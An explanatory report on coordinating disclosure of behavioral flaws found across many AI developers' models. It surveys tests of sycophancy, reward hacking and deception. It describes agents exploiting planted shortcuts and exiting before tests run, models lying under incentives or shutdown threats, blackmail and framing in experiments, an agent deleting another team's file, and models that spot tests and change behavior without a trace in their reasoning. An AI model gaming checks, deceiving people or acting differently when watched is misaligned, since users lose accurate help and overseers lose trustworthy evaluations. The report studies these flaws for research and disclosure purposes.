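# Coordinating the disclosure of behavioral flaws shared by many AI developers

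## What a shared behavioral flaw is and how coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure means telling the organizations that can fix a flaw about it before telling the public, on an agreed timetable. Security researchers and technology companies developed it over some thirty years for weaknesses in software and hardware. More recently, AI researchers have proposed extending it to undesirable tendencies in AI models, such as flattering users or gaming a scoring rule. These tendencies often appear in several competing companies' models at once, and then no single company is responsible for the whole problem.

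Suppose a researcher tests the chatbots of eight companies. In each conversation, a simulated user states a false belief, such as that antibiotics cure the common cold, and asks for advice that takes the belief for granted. Each chatbot endorses the belief in roughly a quarter of its conversations. All eight companies are providers, meaning they offer a model to users. Six are also developers, meaning they trained the model themselves. The other two started with a ninth organization's open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and trained it a little further. The researcher could write to one company, to all eight, to the ninth organization as well, or to nobody, and could publish tomorrow or in three months. Computer security has conventions for deciding whom to tell and when to publish, but there are hardly any for chatbot behavior.

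### Behavioral flaws, vulnerabilities and jailbreaks

The tendency in this example is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Reward hacking is scoring well on a task's measure without doing what the task's author wanted, as when a coding model rewrites the tests its program is supposed to pass. Strategic deception is saying or implying something false to reach a goal, contrary to what the model's own reasoning or other answers indicate. For example, a model selling a used car might note in its reasoning that the car has been in a crash, then tell the buyer that its history is clean. All of these are behavioral flaws, which are undesirable tendencies in how a model acts in ordinary use, without an attacker provoking them.

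A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit to harm a system or its users. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes the stricter definition behind Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalog of known security weaknesses, which requires that exploitation damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of some component. A chatbot that wrongly agrees that antibiotics will treat a user's cold doesn't meet this definition, because it doesn't leak data, corrupt data or go offline. The user's false belief isn't a jailbreak either. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block, and the person who types it is trying to get around those safeguards, while the user with a cold only wants advice and is the one harmed.

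*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) cites two incidents in which lawyers filed court briefs containing case law that chatbots had made up. The lawyers, their clients and the courts were all harmed, even though nobody had attacked anything.

The same paper describes a trial of flaw reporting at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where 495 participants prepared 200 reports on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The judges turned most reports back at the first stage, most often because a report showed one instance of a known kind of failure and no systematic pattern. They first added a small bounty of $50 for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic failures, and then had to stop paying it for jailbreaks because participants could mass-produce them. Cattell and colleagues make the underlying point with a spam filter. Everyone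 expects a filter to misjudge some emails, so a report of one missed email is nearly useless, while a recipe for getting past the filter is valuable. Evidence of sycophancy likewise has to be a rate over a fair sample, and somebody has to decide what rate is too high. (A few failures are bad enough that once is too often, but agreeing about a cold remedy is probably not among them.)

### Disclosure between one finder and one vendor

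The simplest case has two parties, the finder of a weakness and the vendor that can repair it. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts an international standard to describe this case. It comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, whose guidance much of the security community follows. The finder first reports the weakness to the vendor. The vendor checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against its other work. It then develops and tests a remedy, ideally a software patch, and the finder confirms that the remedy works. Both publish advisories. Finally, the people who run the product install the fix, and they remain exposed until they do.

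Validation and repair are the two steps in this sequence that are hard to apply to a chatbot's tendencies. A company can change a hosted model without visibly changing its version, and Cattell and colleagues observe that outsiders then cannot reproduce the original finding. Repair may mean retraining the model, altering its architecture or redefining its purpose, and it has no clear end point. A company might reduce its model's rate of agreement with false beliefs from 25 percent to 8, and the finder and the company could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as fixed.

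When the two parties cannot settle things themselves, they can bring in a coordinator, a third party that passes reports to the affected organizations and manages timing. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from FIRST, an international association of security response teams, treats the role as optional and recommends it mainly when a finder has trouble reaching a vendor or several vendors must act.

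CERT/CC analysts examine a report and decide whether to take it on. They decline some valid reports because the weakness is minor or time is short. If they accept, they try to contact the vendor and plan a publication date. They help with the patch if necessary and warn downstream vendors, which build the product into their own products. A week or two before the publication date, they send a draft advisory to the vendor and the finder for comment. If the vendor never replies, CERT/CC sends a reminder and then publishes anyway. The finder can still publish alone at any time, so CERT/CC controls the timing only as long as the finder cooperates.

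### Embargoes and deadlines

An embargo is the period of silence before publication. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* describes it as an informal agreement among the participants not to publish until some future point, while vendors prepare defenses. The agreement is not a contract, and any participant may refuse the terms or leave early. The usual penalty is that others may be less willing to cooperate in later cases. Red Hat, the Linux company, describes an embargo as a temporary head start for defenders and favors keeping it under 30 days.

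Embargoes tend to fail as more people join and as time passes, so CERT/CC recommends including the smallest group that can deal with the problem and setting a definite end date, between a few days and a few months away. But under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC generally shares information early with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products do not have the weakness. An embargo covering eight rival AI companies and the maker of an open-weight model would be large from the start.

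CERT/CC publishes vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report by default, whether or not a patch exists. It says that 45 days is already hard for a large organization to meet, and that announcing a weakness nobody is exploiting yet may not serve public safety. But it also says that if no responsible body publishes, finders often feel they have to go public themselves to make a vendor act. CERT/CC shortens the period when it has evidence of exploitation and lengthens it when the fix requires changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system.

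Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, has long given vendors 90 days to fix a vulnerability before publishing it. From 2021 it added 30 days for users to install the patch. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on November 13, 2026 that the team had dropped the extra month and would publish at 90 days, whether or not the vulnerability was fixed. The limit falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 on January 3, 2028. The team made these changes because language models help attackers find the same bugs sooner and work out a weakness from its patch almost immediately, so withholding details after a patch protects few people. The models also help Project Zero find several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which leaves little time to negotiate over each. The team is lowering the limit in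 stages because vendors objected that an immediate cut would expose unfixed weaknesses to attackers. It still grants rare exceptions, as it did for the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws.

This reasoning depends on the risk from attackers. Delaying publication is useful while it keeps them from learning about a flaw they could exploit, and less useful when they are likely to find the flaw anyway. The benefit of delay is much less clear for the eight chatbots. Publication might warn users to check the advice about antibiotics, and it gives attackers nothing obvious to exploit. The companies might still want time to check the measurements or prepare a fix, which is a weaker reason for some delay.

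Researchers can also announce that a flaw exists without publishing its details. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would name the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, while withholding the technical details. Such a notice reveals little about a coding error deep inside a phone's operating system, but a notice that named sycophancy as the flaw would reveal most of the finding.

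### Horizontal and vertical spread

CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* distinguishes two ways one weakness can end up in many products. In vertical spread, the products share a component, and a single fix to that component must pass down to everyone who builds on it. Android phones are the standard example. The developer of a faulty software library fixes it, Google adds the fix to Android, the phone maker updates its own version of Android, and the network carrier tests and customizes the result before customers receive it. Each extra step makes the fix less likely to arrive in good time, or at all.

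Horizontal spread, where many vendors have each made the same mistake in their own product, is rarer in software and harder to manage. Each vendor must make its own fix. In 2002 researchers found vulnerabilities of this kind in products using the Simple Network Management Protocol, a common standard for managing network equipment. CERT/CC still ranks the case among the most complex it has coordinated. Sometimes vendors that have never dealt with each other make the same mistake because they copied flawed code from the same book or online tutorial.

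The eight chatbots show both patterns. The six companies that trained their own models face horizontal spread. The other two offer derivatives, which are models made from another model by further training, merging, compression or imitation of its outputs. Their sycophancy may have come vertically from the ninth organization. But if one of the six used distillation, training its model on the outputs of a competitor's model, it also has an upstream source that it may prefer not to name. An outside researcher who has only the rates cannot tell which of these explanations is correct.

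Timing is harder in horizontal cases because, as FIRST warns, one vendor's published fix can reveal that other vendors' products have the same vulnerability. Coordinators therefore try to have everyone release together. CERT/CC concedes that this is almost never entirely fair, because either someone downstream gets no warning or vendors that have finished must wait for those that have not. AI researchers seldom reach the stage of coordinating a release. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many either report nothing or tell only one developer, although a flaw in one system is often present in others. They propose an AI Disclosure Coordination Center to route reports more widely.

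### From vulnerabilities to flaws

Coordinated flaw disclosure, proposed by Cattell and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to adapt the security procedure to AI. They observe that many serious complaints about AI, especially about bias, do not meet the definition of a vulnerability, so they instead use the term "flaw" for any unexpected model behavior "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Intent covers a model's stated purpose, intended uses and expected performance, and scope covers its boundaries, including its known limitations. The developer writes both into an expanded version of the model card, the document that describes a model to its users.

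A user who believes that a model has departed from its model card submits sample inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced. The vendor checks that the samples support the complaint, then decides whether the behavior falls within the card's scope and violates its intent. If the vendor rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data the vendor does not want to show the user. Accepted samples stay on file for retesting because the behavior may return in a later version of the model.

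Developers intend different things for their models, so the same behavior can be a flaw in one model and not in another. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's Llama 2, which has an extensive model card, with an early model from the French company Mistral, a base for others to adapt, whose card is too sparse for their process. This dependence on intent gives odd results for the eight chatbots. A company that promises accurate health information has a flaw, while one whose card already lists excessive agreement as a known limitation may have none, even at an identical rate, because one purpose of the scope statement is to exclude known problems that the company will not or cannot resolve within a year. A company could also dispute whether sycophancy is unexpected, since it is now so familiar.

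The DEF CON trial of this proposal produced such a case. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, although its model card could be read as supporting that use. The panel rewrote the card to rule out legal advice, which gave readers a useful warning but didn't change the model's answers. McGregor and colleagues defend relying on stated intent because, they argue, nobody can show a violation without it. That seems right, but it also lets a developer resolve some flaws by narrowing the model's stated uses without fixing the model.

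Cattell and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, that purpose comes into scope whether or not the developer planned for it. They don't set the threshold, but asking a chatbot about a cold would presumably meet any sensible one. Their panel could also recommend publishing a harm that falls outside the card. But the procedure has no step for notifying other vendors whose models behave the same way. Each report involves one submitter, one vendor and one card. Two years later, *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a reporting system for AI flaws, still identified flaws that affect several AI systems at once as a particular challenge for coordination.

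The researcher with the eight chatbots therefore has three decisions to make, and security practice doesn't fully settle any of them. The first is whether to notify only the eight companies, or also the ninth organization, whose model two of them adapted, and developers whose models nobody has tested yet. The second is whether to have an embargo at all, since no attacker is waiting to exploit the flaw and users will keep receiving the bad advice while the embargo lasts. The third is which company is responsible for the repair if each can say that its competitors' models do the same.

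## Tests that find the same behavior in models from different developers

The eight chatbots in the example are fictional, but researchers have run many tests of the same design since 2025. They give the same tasks to models from competing companies and count how often each model misbehaves. Most of these tests find the behavior in models from every company tested, but the rates vary much more than in the example, often from a few percent to well over half. A company with the best score on one test can have the worst on another. Most of the testers work outside the companies, although OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025.

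### Sycophancy

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models from seven developers with human advice-givers. The study used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had voted that the writer was in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful or irresponsible acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. For the advice requests and the harmful acts, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer explicitly endorsed the user's action, explicitly declined to endorse it, or did neither. The endorsement rate is the number of endorsements divided by the number of answers that took an explicit position.

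Humans endorsed the user's action in 39 percent of the advice cases, and the models did so in 87 percent on average, a gap of 48 percentage points that the paper incorrectly describes as 48 percent more. On the Reddit posts, the models cleared the writer 51 percent of the time. In the study's 2025 preprint, endorsement rates for the harmful acts ranged from 22 percent for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to 71 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Gemini 1.5 Flash was at 25 percent, Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 29, GPT-5 at 57, and two Mistral models at 24 and 40.

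The ranking of the models depends on which answers are counted. GPT-5 took an explicit position in only 502 of its 6,421 answers about harmful acts. Cheng and colleagues left out the rest because human annotators could not reliably tell an implied endorsement from a neutral answer. When all answers are counted, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the act in 4 percent and Gemini in 9 percent, which reverses their order. OpenAI could fairly point this out if it received a notice about the 57 percent figure. The general finding is more robust than the ranking, because nine of the 11 models still endorse more than humans do on the advice requests when all answers are counted.

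The same study tested how sycophancy affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. Those whose chatbot took their side were about 25 percent more convinced that they were right and 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends than those whose chatbot was instructed to treat their actions as unjustified. The effect would probably be smaller in comparison with a neutral adviser. Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues infer that developers have little incentive to remove the behavior, so a private notice alone may not achieve much.

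Newer models show a similar spread. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) covers 17 models and reports sycophancy in 40 percent of cases for Mistral's models, 35 percent for Qwen and 30 percent for Gemma, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's GPT models and 11 percent for Gemini. All eight closed models, whose parameters are not public, had rates of 17.5 percent or less. Google makes both Gemma, which is open-weight, and Gemini, which is closed, so models from the same company can have very different rates. The topic mattered nearly as much as the model. Averaged over all the models, the rate was 39 percent for questions about education and 13 percent for questions about health, which would include the false belief about antibiotics.

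Small changes in wording can also alter how the models rank. *SWAY* (2026) scores six models for sycophancy while varying how users phrase their views. When the user expressed a firm view of a Reddit dilemma as a plain statement, Claude Opus scored 0.22 and Gemma 0.55, but when the user phrased it as an imperative, Claude Opus scored 0.51 and Gemma 0.49. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which just asking "are you sure?" made models change 46 percent of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

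Models are also difficult to compare because they may be scored on different questions. Some tests count only the questions that a model answers correctly before the user pushes back, so a weaker model is scored on a smaller and easier set. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) checks whether this affects its ranking of models from five developers by recomputing their rates on the 126 items that all five had answered correctly. Mistral Small 4 remained the most sycophantic, and Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.2 the least. In longer conversations, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped second and third place. A ranking can therefore be fairly stable within a single test.

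### Reward hacking

Most recent tests of reward hacking use agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps with tools such as a file system. ImpossibleBench, an early example, gives agents coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent that passes must have broken the rules. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, object that an agent facing an obviously broken task may repair the tests and openly report it, which a user might want. Their tasks look possible, make clear that the user expects honest work, and contain a planted shortcut. In one, an agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken. The image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. The agent is allowed to notice the pointer, but trying to read the file counts as cheating.

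Phan and colleagues ran nine agents from seven developers on ten categories of task and averaged the categories equally. The scores ran from 11.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7. Claude Fable 5.1, also from Anthropic, scored 46 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol scored 47 and 72. (One of the ten categories is sycophancy, which they measure by how far a model shifts a forecast toward the user's view. The other nine count cheating.)

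The averages hide differences between tasks and between agents. On mathematical research, every agent sought a planted proof in more than half of its attempts, including Claude Opus 5.5 at 62 percent. On software repairs, three agents never looked for the existing fix, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so on 68 percent of tasks. This evidence suggests that agents from all seven developers tend to seek ready-made proofs, but that only some tend to look up software fixes.

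Other tests use different kinds of shortcuts. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) covers tasks that require tools. Some models took shortcuts aimed at the measurement itself. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had reported similar behavior in OpenAI's o3 in 2025. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning assignments. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker on December 1, 2026. The tracker runs each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

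| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| *BAITBENCH* | 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) | 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| *CheatBench* | 11.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 77.9% (Grok 4.7) |
| Gray Swan tracker | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

Anthropic's models have the lowest rate in two of these tests and the highest in a third. The tests used different versions of the models, so some of this variation may reflect real changes between releases. But Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, ran the same models through 21 text games with several kinds of planted loophole, and found that a model's rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another.

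Some of the variation comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Phan and colleagues ran six models twice, once in the developer's own harness and once in a general-purpose one. The average cheating rate for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was 41.6 percent in Meta's harness and 96.6 percent in the general-purpose one. A business that buys access to the model and supplies its own harness could see far more cheating than Meta does, and a notice sent only to Meta would not reach that business.

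Instructions also affect the results, but more for some models than others. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt cut GPT-6 Astra's score from 47 percent to 3, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75 to 59. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt stressing valid results lowered the average rate by about six percentage points. A provider might find an extra line in the prompt sufficient for one model but need the developer to retrain another.

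Studies disagree somewhat about whether the problem is going away. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which covers eight models and twenty coding tasks, concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported earlier. That conclusion is too broad, because it rests on one model, Claude Opus 4.8, tested only on coding. Claude Opus 5 averaged 49 percent on the *CheatBench* agent tasks in Anthropic's own harness. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) finds that violations on five other sets of agent tasks generally rose from one release to the next, although the rates also depend on how many loopholes the tasks leave open. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

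### Strategic deception

Deception is harder to count, because a false statement may be an honest mistake. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a review of deception tests, explains that a tester must show that the falsehood serves a goal. One common method is to change the model's incentives and see whether it makes more false statements. Another, used in the MASK benchmark (2025), is to ask the model what it believes before putting it under pressure.

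*DecepEval* (2026) applies the first method to nine leading models, with 1,532 test cases covering 28 professional situations. Each case has a neutral version and a second version that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict of interest. The task states the relevant facts, so the testers can compare what the agent knew with what it said. An agent that makes the same error in both versions is probably incompetent, while one that errs only in the second is more likely deceiving. Deception increased across models in the second version, including in models that seldom deceived in the neutral one.

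*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Nouri, 2026) used the guessing game Twenty Questions to test whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-3-235B would lie. Each model chose an object, and the researchers then split the conversation into parallel branches. They could identify a lie when a model denied its object in every branch, because those answers contradicted each other. The game had a neutral version, one with a penalty for losing, and one that threatened the model with shutdown. Changing only this framing was enough to bring out deception.

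*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests customer service agents in eight fields, where they have an incentive to mislead customers about matters the agents can look up. The models differed substantially in how often they lied, and this was distinct from how well they could lie when told to. A model that lies well when told to may therefore rarely lie in ordinary use, and only its rate of lying in ordinary use is evidence of a behavioral flaw.

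Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments gave 16 models from several developers a chance to blackmail a fictional executive. These experiments are often cited alongside tests of lying, but a model can blackmail someone without saying anything false. A researcher who combined both kinds of result in one notice would be reporting two different flaws as if they were the same.

### How the threshold changes the list of companies

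Suppose a researcher gives the same sycophancy test to three companies' models. Model A agrees with the false belief in 5 percent of conversations, model B in 20 percent and model C in 60 percent. Each figure comes from a sample, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. Its width depends heavily on how many conversations the researcher ran. These are the intervals by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions:

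| Model and measured rate | 20 conversations | 100 conversations | 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 5% | 1–24% | 2–11% | 4–7% |
| B, 20% | 8–42% | 13–29% | 18–23% |
| C, 60% | 39–78% | 50–69% | 57–63% |

In the column for 100 conversations, if any rate above 1 percent counts as a flaw, all three companies have it and should hear about it. With a threshold of 10 percent, B and C are clearly over, and A might be, since its interval reaches 11 percent. At 25 percent, only C is clearly over. B might be, but going by the measured rates, the flaw is no longer shared. With 20 conversations, the researcher could not be confident that A and B differ.

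A private notice does the recipient little harm, so when results are uncertain, it seems reasonable to send one to any company whose interval reaches the threshold. The researcher should publicly say that a company's model has the flaw only if the whole interval lies above the threshold. At a threshold of 10 percent, the researcher would write to A, B and C but publicly name only B and C.

With real scores, too, the threshold changes which developers are on the list. On the overall *CheatBench* results, a threshold of 50 percent includes five of the seven developers. Lowering it to 40 percent adds Anthropic, and lowering it to 10 percent adds Meta. Low scores can also mislead when samples are small. Claude Opus 5.5 never opened the hidden scoring guide in twenty drawing tasks, but a model that opens it 15 percent of the time would still have about a one-in-26 chance of not opening it in any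 of the twenty.

Cheng and colleagues offer a less arbitrary threshold, the rate at which humans show the same behavior. On advice requests, all 11 models they tested exceeded the human rate of 39 percent. This threshold works only where comparable human answers exist. Cheng and colleagues took theirs mostly from popular Reddit replies, with some from advice columnists, and say these answers probably reflect American norms.

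### What equal scores can hide

Two models can have the same cheating rate for different reasons. To cheat on a *CheatBench* task, an agent usually has to find the planted clue and then act on it. One agent might find every clue and use half of them, while another finds half and uses all of them. Both would score 50 percent, but the second would cheat more if its developer made it better at searching files. Phan and colleagues found that the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came across fewer clues than newer models and also used a smaller share of the ones they found, so their lower scores come partly from weaker searching. Equal scores also don't show whether the flaw spread horizontally or vertically, which training experiments would have to test.

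The scenarios can also push models toward the behavior. One *CheatBench* puzzle asks agents to count about a thousand jigsaw pieces, but the checker rejects the correct count and accepts only an unrelated number planted in a file. This shows what an agent does when honest work keeps failing, but it gives little evidence of how often users will encounter the behavior. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in a chess task so that it no longer asked agents to beat the best chess programs, GPT-6 Astra's cheating fell from 90 percent of games to 15 percent.

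The same model name can also refer to versions that behave differently. Cheng and colleagues tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which came before the update that users widely criticized as too sycophantic. Someone who tested "GPT-4o" after that update could get a very different rate and wrongly conclude that one of the tests was faulty. A useful notice has to give the exact model version and the date of each test, and even then the company may have replaced the model before anyone reads the notice.

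### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which may change how it acts. It complicates every comparison above because some models recognize tests more often than others. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), UK AISI warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The essay *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw Meta's Muse Spark express evaluation awareness more often than any model it had tested before.

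*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by LessWrong forum contributor peralice (2026), describes an experiment in which telling two models that they were being tested distorted a comparison between them. When a line at the start of the task identified it as part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 percent to 7, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. The added line doubled the gap between the models, from 23 points to 46. peralice spent a few days on the experiment, which used one task, and calls it very tentative.

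Agents that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. In *CheatBench*, agents cheated in 75 percent of the episodes where they said they suspected a test of their honesty and in 62 percent of the others. This difference doesn't show that suspicion causes cheating, since an agent generally has to find the bait before it can suspect it or take it.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and a wrong description pushed its score in the opposite direction from a correct one. So a model that misjudges what a test measures can look less safe than it is, and a researcher could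 notify a company about behavior that its users seldom see.

Testers cannot simply discard the runs in which a model mentions a test, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. The same essay on evaluation awareness describes research on the internal workings of Anthropic's Mythos, which found that the model recognized tests and adjusted its behavior without any trace in its written reasoning. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, UK AISI researchers Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined both how readily models distinguish tests from real use and how well they can do so.

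The distortion also differs between countries and over time. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models showed almost no evaluation awareness until early 2026, then came close to American models within a few months. If awareness makes models behave better during tests, older comparisons made American models look better than they were.

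The most direct check is to compare test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but outside researchers rarely have records of real use. The companies do, so researchers have some reason to contact them before publishing, even when there is no attacker to worry about. Each company can then check whether the flaw appears among its own users.

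## Training experiments on where shared flaws come from and whether they can be removed

Two chatbots can endorse the same false belief equally often for unrelated reasons. To find the cause, researchers train copies of one model in slightly different ways and compare the results. If sycophancy rises when only the preference ratings change, the ratings caused it. The cause matters for disclosure because a company can only fix causes it controls.

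Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates example answers from people or other models. In preference training, it becomes more likely to give the kind of answer that raters chose over an alternative. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and a program or another model scores the attempts. Researchers have traced behavioral flaws to each of these stages.

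### Ratings that reward agreement

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people like to hear they are right, and models learn this from their ratings. It goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which examined assistants whose developers had all used human feedback. The researchers took pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, described each pair by 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the rater had preferred. The statistical model was right for 71.3 percent of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, raters favored the answer that matched the user's beliefs.

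Even a slight preference of this kind can grow during training. Suppose a model flatters the user in 20 percent of its answers, but in 30 percent of its highest-scoring ones. Training makes the model's output more like its high-scoring answers, so the rate climbs above 20 percent, and further training can push it higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that sycophancy rises when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers.

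Newer measurements suggest that the preference for agreeable answers is often weak. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared three public datasets. They subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's dataset and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and much of the agreement was appropriate because the user was right.

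The datasets differ most where agreeing with the user does harm. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavored it. A developer's choice of raters therefore affects how much flattery its model learns. Public datasets also make it harder to decide whom to notify, because several companies may have trained on the same votes without ever sharing a model. The dataset's maintainers could then warn all of them.

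Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested two other possible causes. Some developers have an AI judge score answers by written criteria, and criteria that stress values such as empathy might reward flattery. Such criteria raised inappropriate agreement by only 2.95 points compared with criteria that played the same values down, even though the researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble. The largest effect they found came from inserting a profile of the user just before the question, which involves no training. It raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points on average across 14 models. A provider that adds a memory feature to someone else's model could therefore make it more sycophantic without the developer seeing the change.

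### Scoring that rewards cheating

Reward hacking has a more direct cause. If a program checks a model's code by running tests, and the model makes the tests pass without solving the problem, reinforcement learning strengthens that behavior. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on its training tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Outsiders could not check this directly because they did not have the training tasks or Claude's parameters.

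Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at UK AISI with four open-weight models, two from the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 series and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS series. They gave the models programming problems with three known loopholes, such as exiting the program with a success code before the tests could run. In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them under most training settings. In another, the models learned about the loopholes only from some 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts. Of the four, just the two Olmo models then learned to cheat.

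Misbehavior beyond cheating varied across tests and models. In one of the most misaligned Olmo runs, the model framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65 percent of trials on one test but scored between 2.5 and 5.5 percent on three others. The larger GPT-OSS model became less misaligned in one setting. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a similar experiment in which GPT-OSS 120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 learned to reward hack without becoming egregiously misaligned. The evidence that faulty scoring teaches cheating is strong and covers models from several developers. How far cheating leads to other misconduct seems to depend on the model and on details of the training.

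Reinforcement learning isn't always the immediate source of a flaw, though. Researchers at Google DeepMind compared finished Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two behaved similarly on most safety measures, including a coding task that allowed cheating. The researchers caution against applying this result to other companies' models. One possible explanation is that an earlier model learned the habit and later models acquired it by training on example answers the earlier model wrote.

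### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through text that has no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats. They have it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982", and discard any output that mentions the trait. They then fine-tune a second copy, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked to name its favorite animal, the student sometimes chooses cats. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model.

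Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. In a simplified version of the argument, the teacher's parameters equal the student's plus a small change Δ. On any prompt, their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J gives how much each output changes with each parameter. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The dot product of this step and Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. So the student never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves a little toward it, even if the prompt is only about numbers. If part of Δ makes the teacher's outputs favor cats, the student's may come to favor them too. This is no longer guaranteed when the two models start from different parameters.

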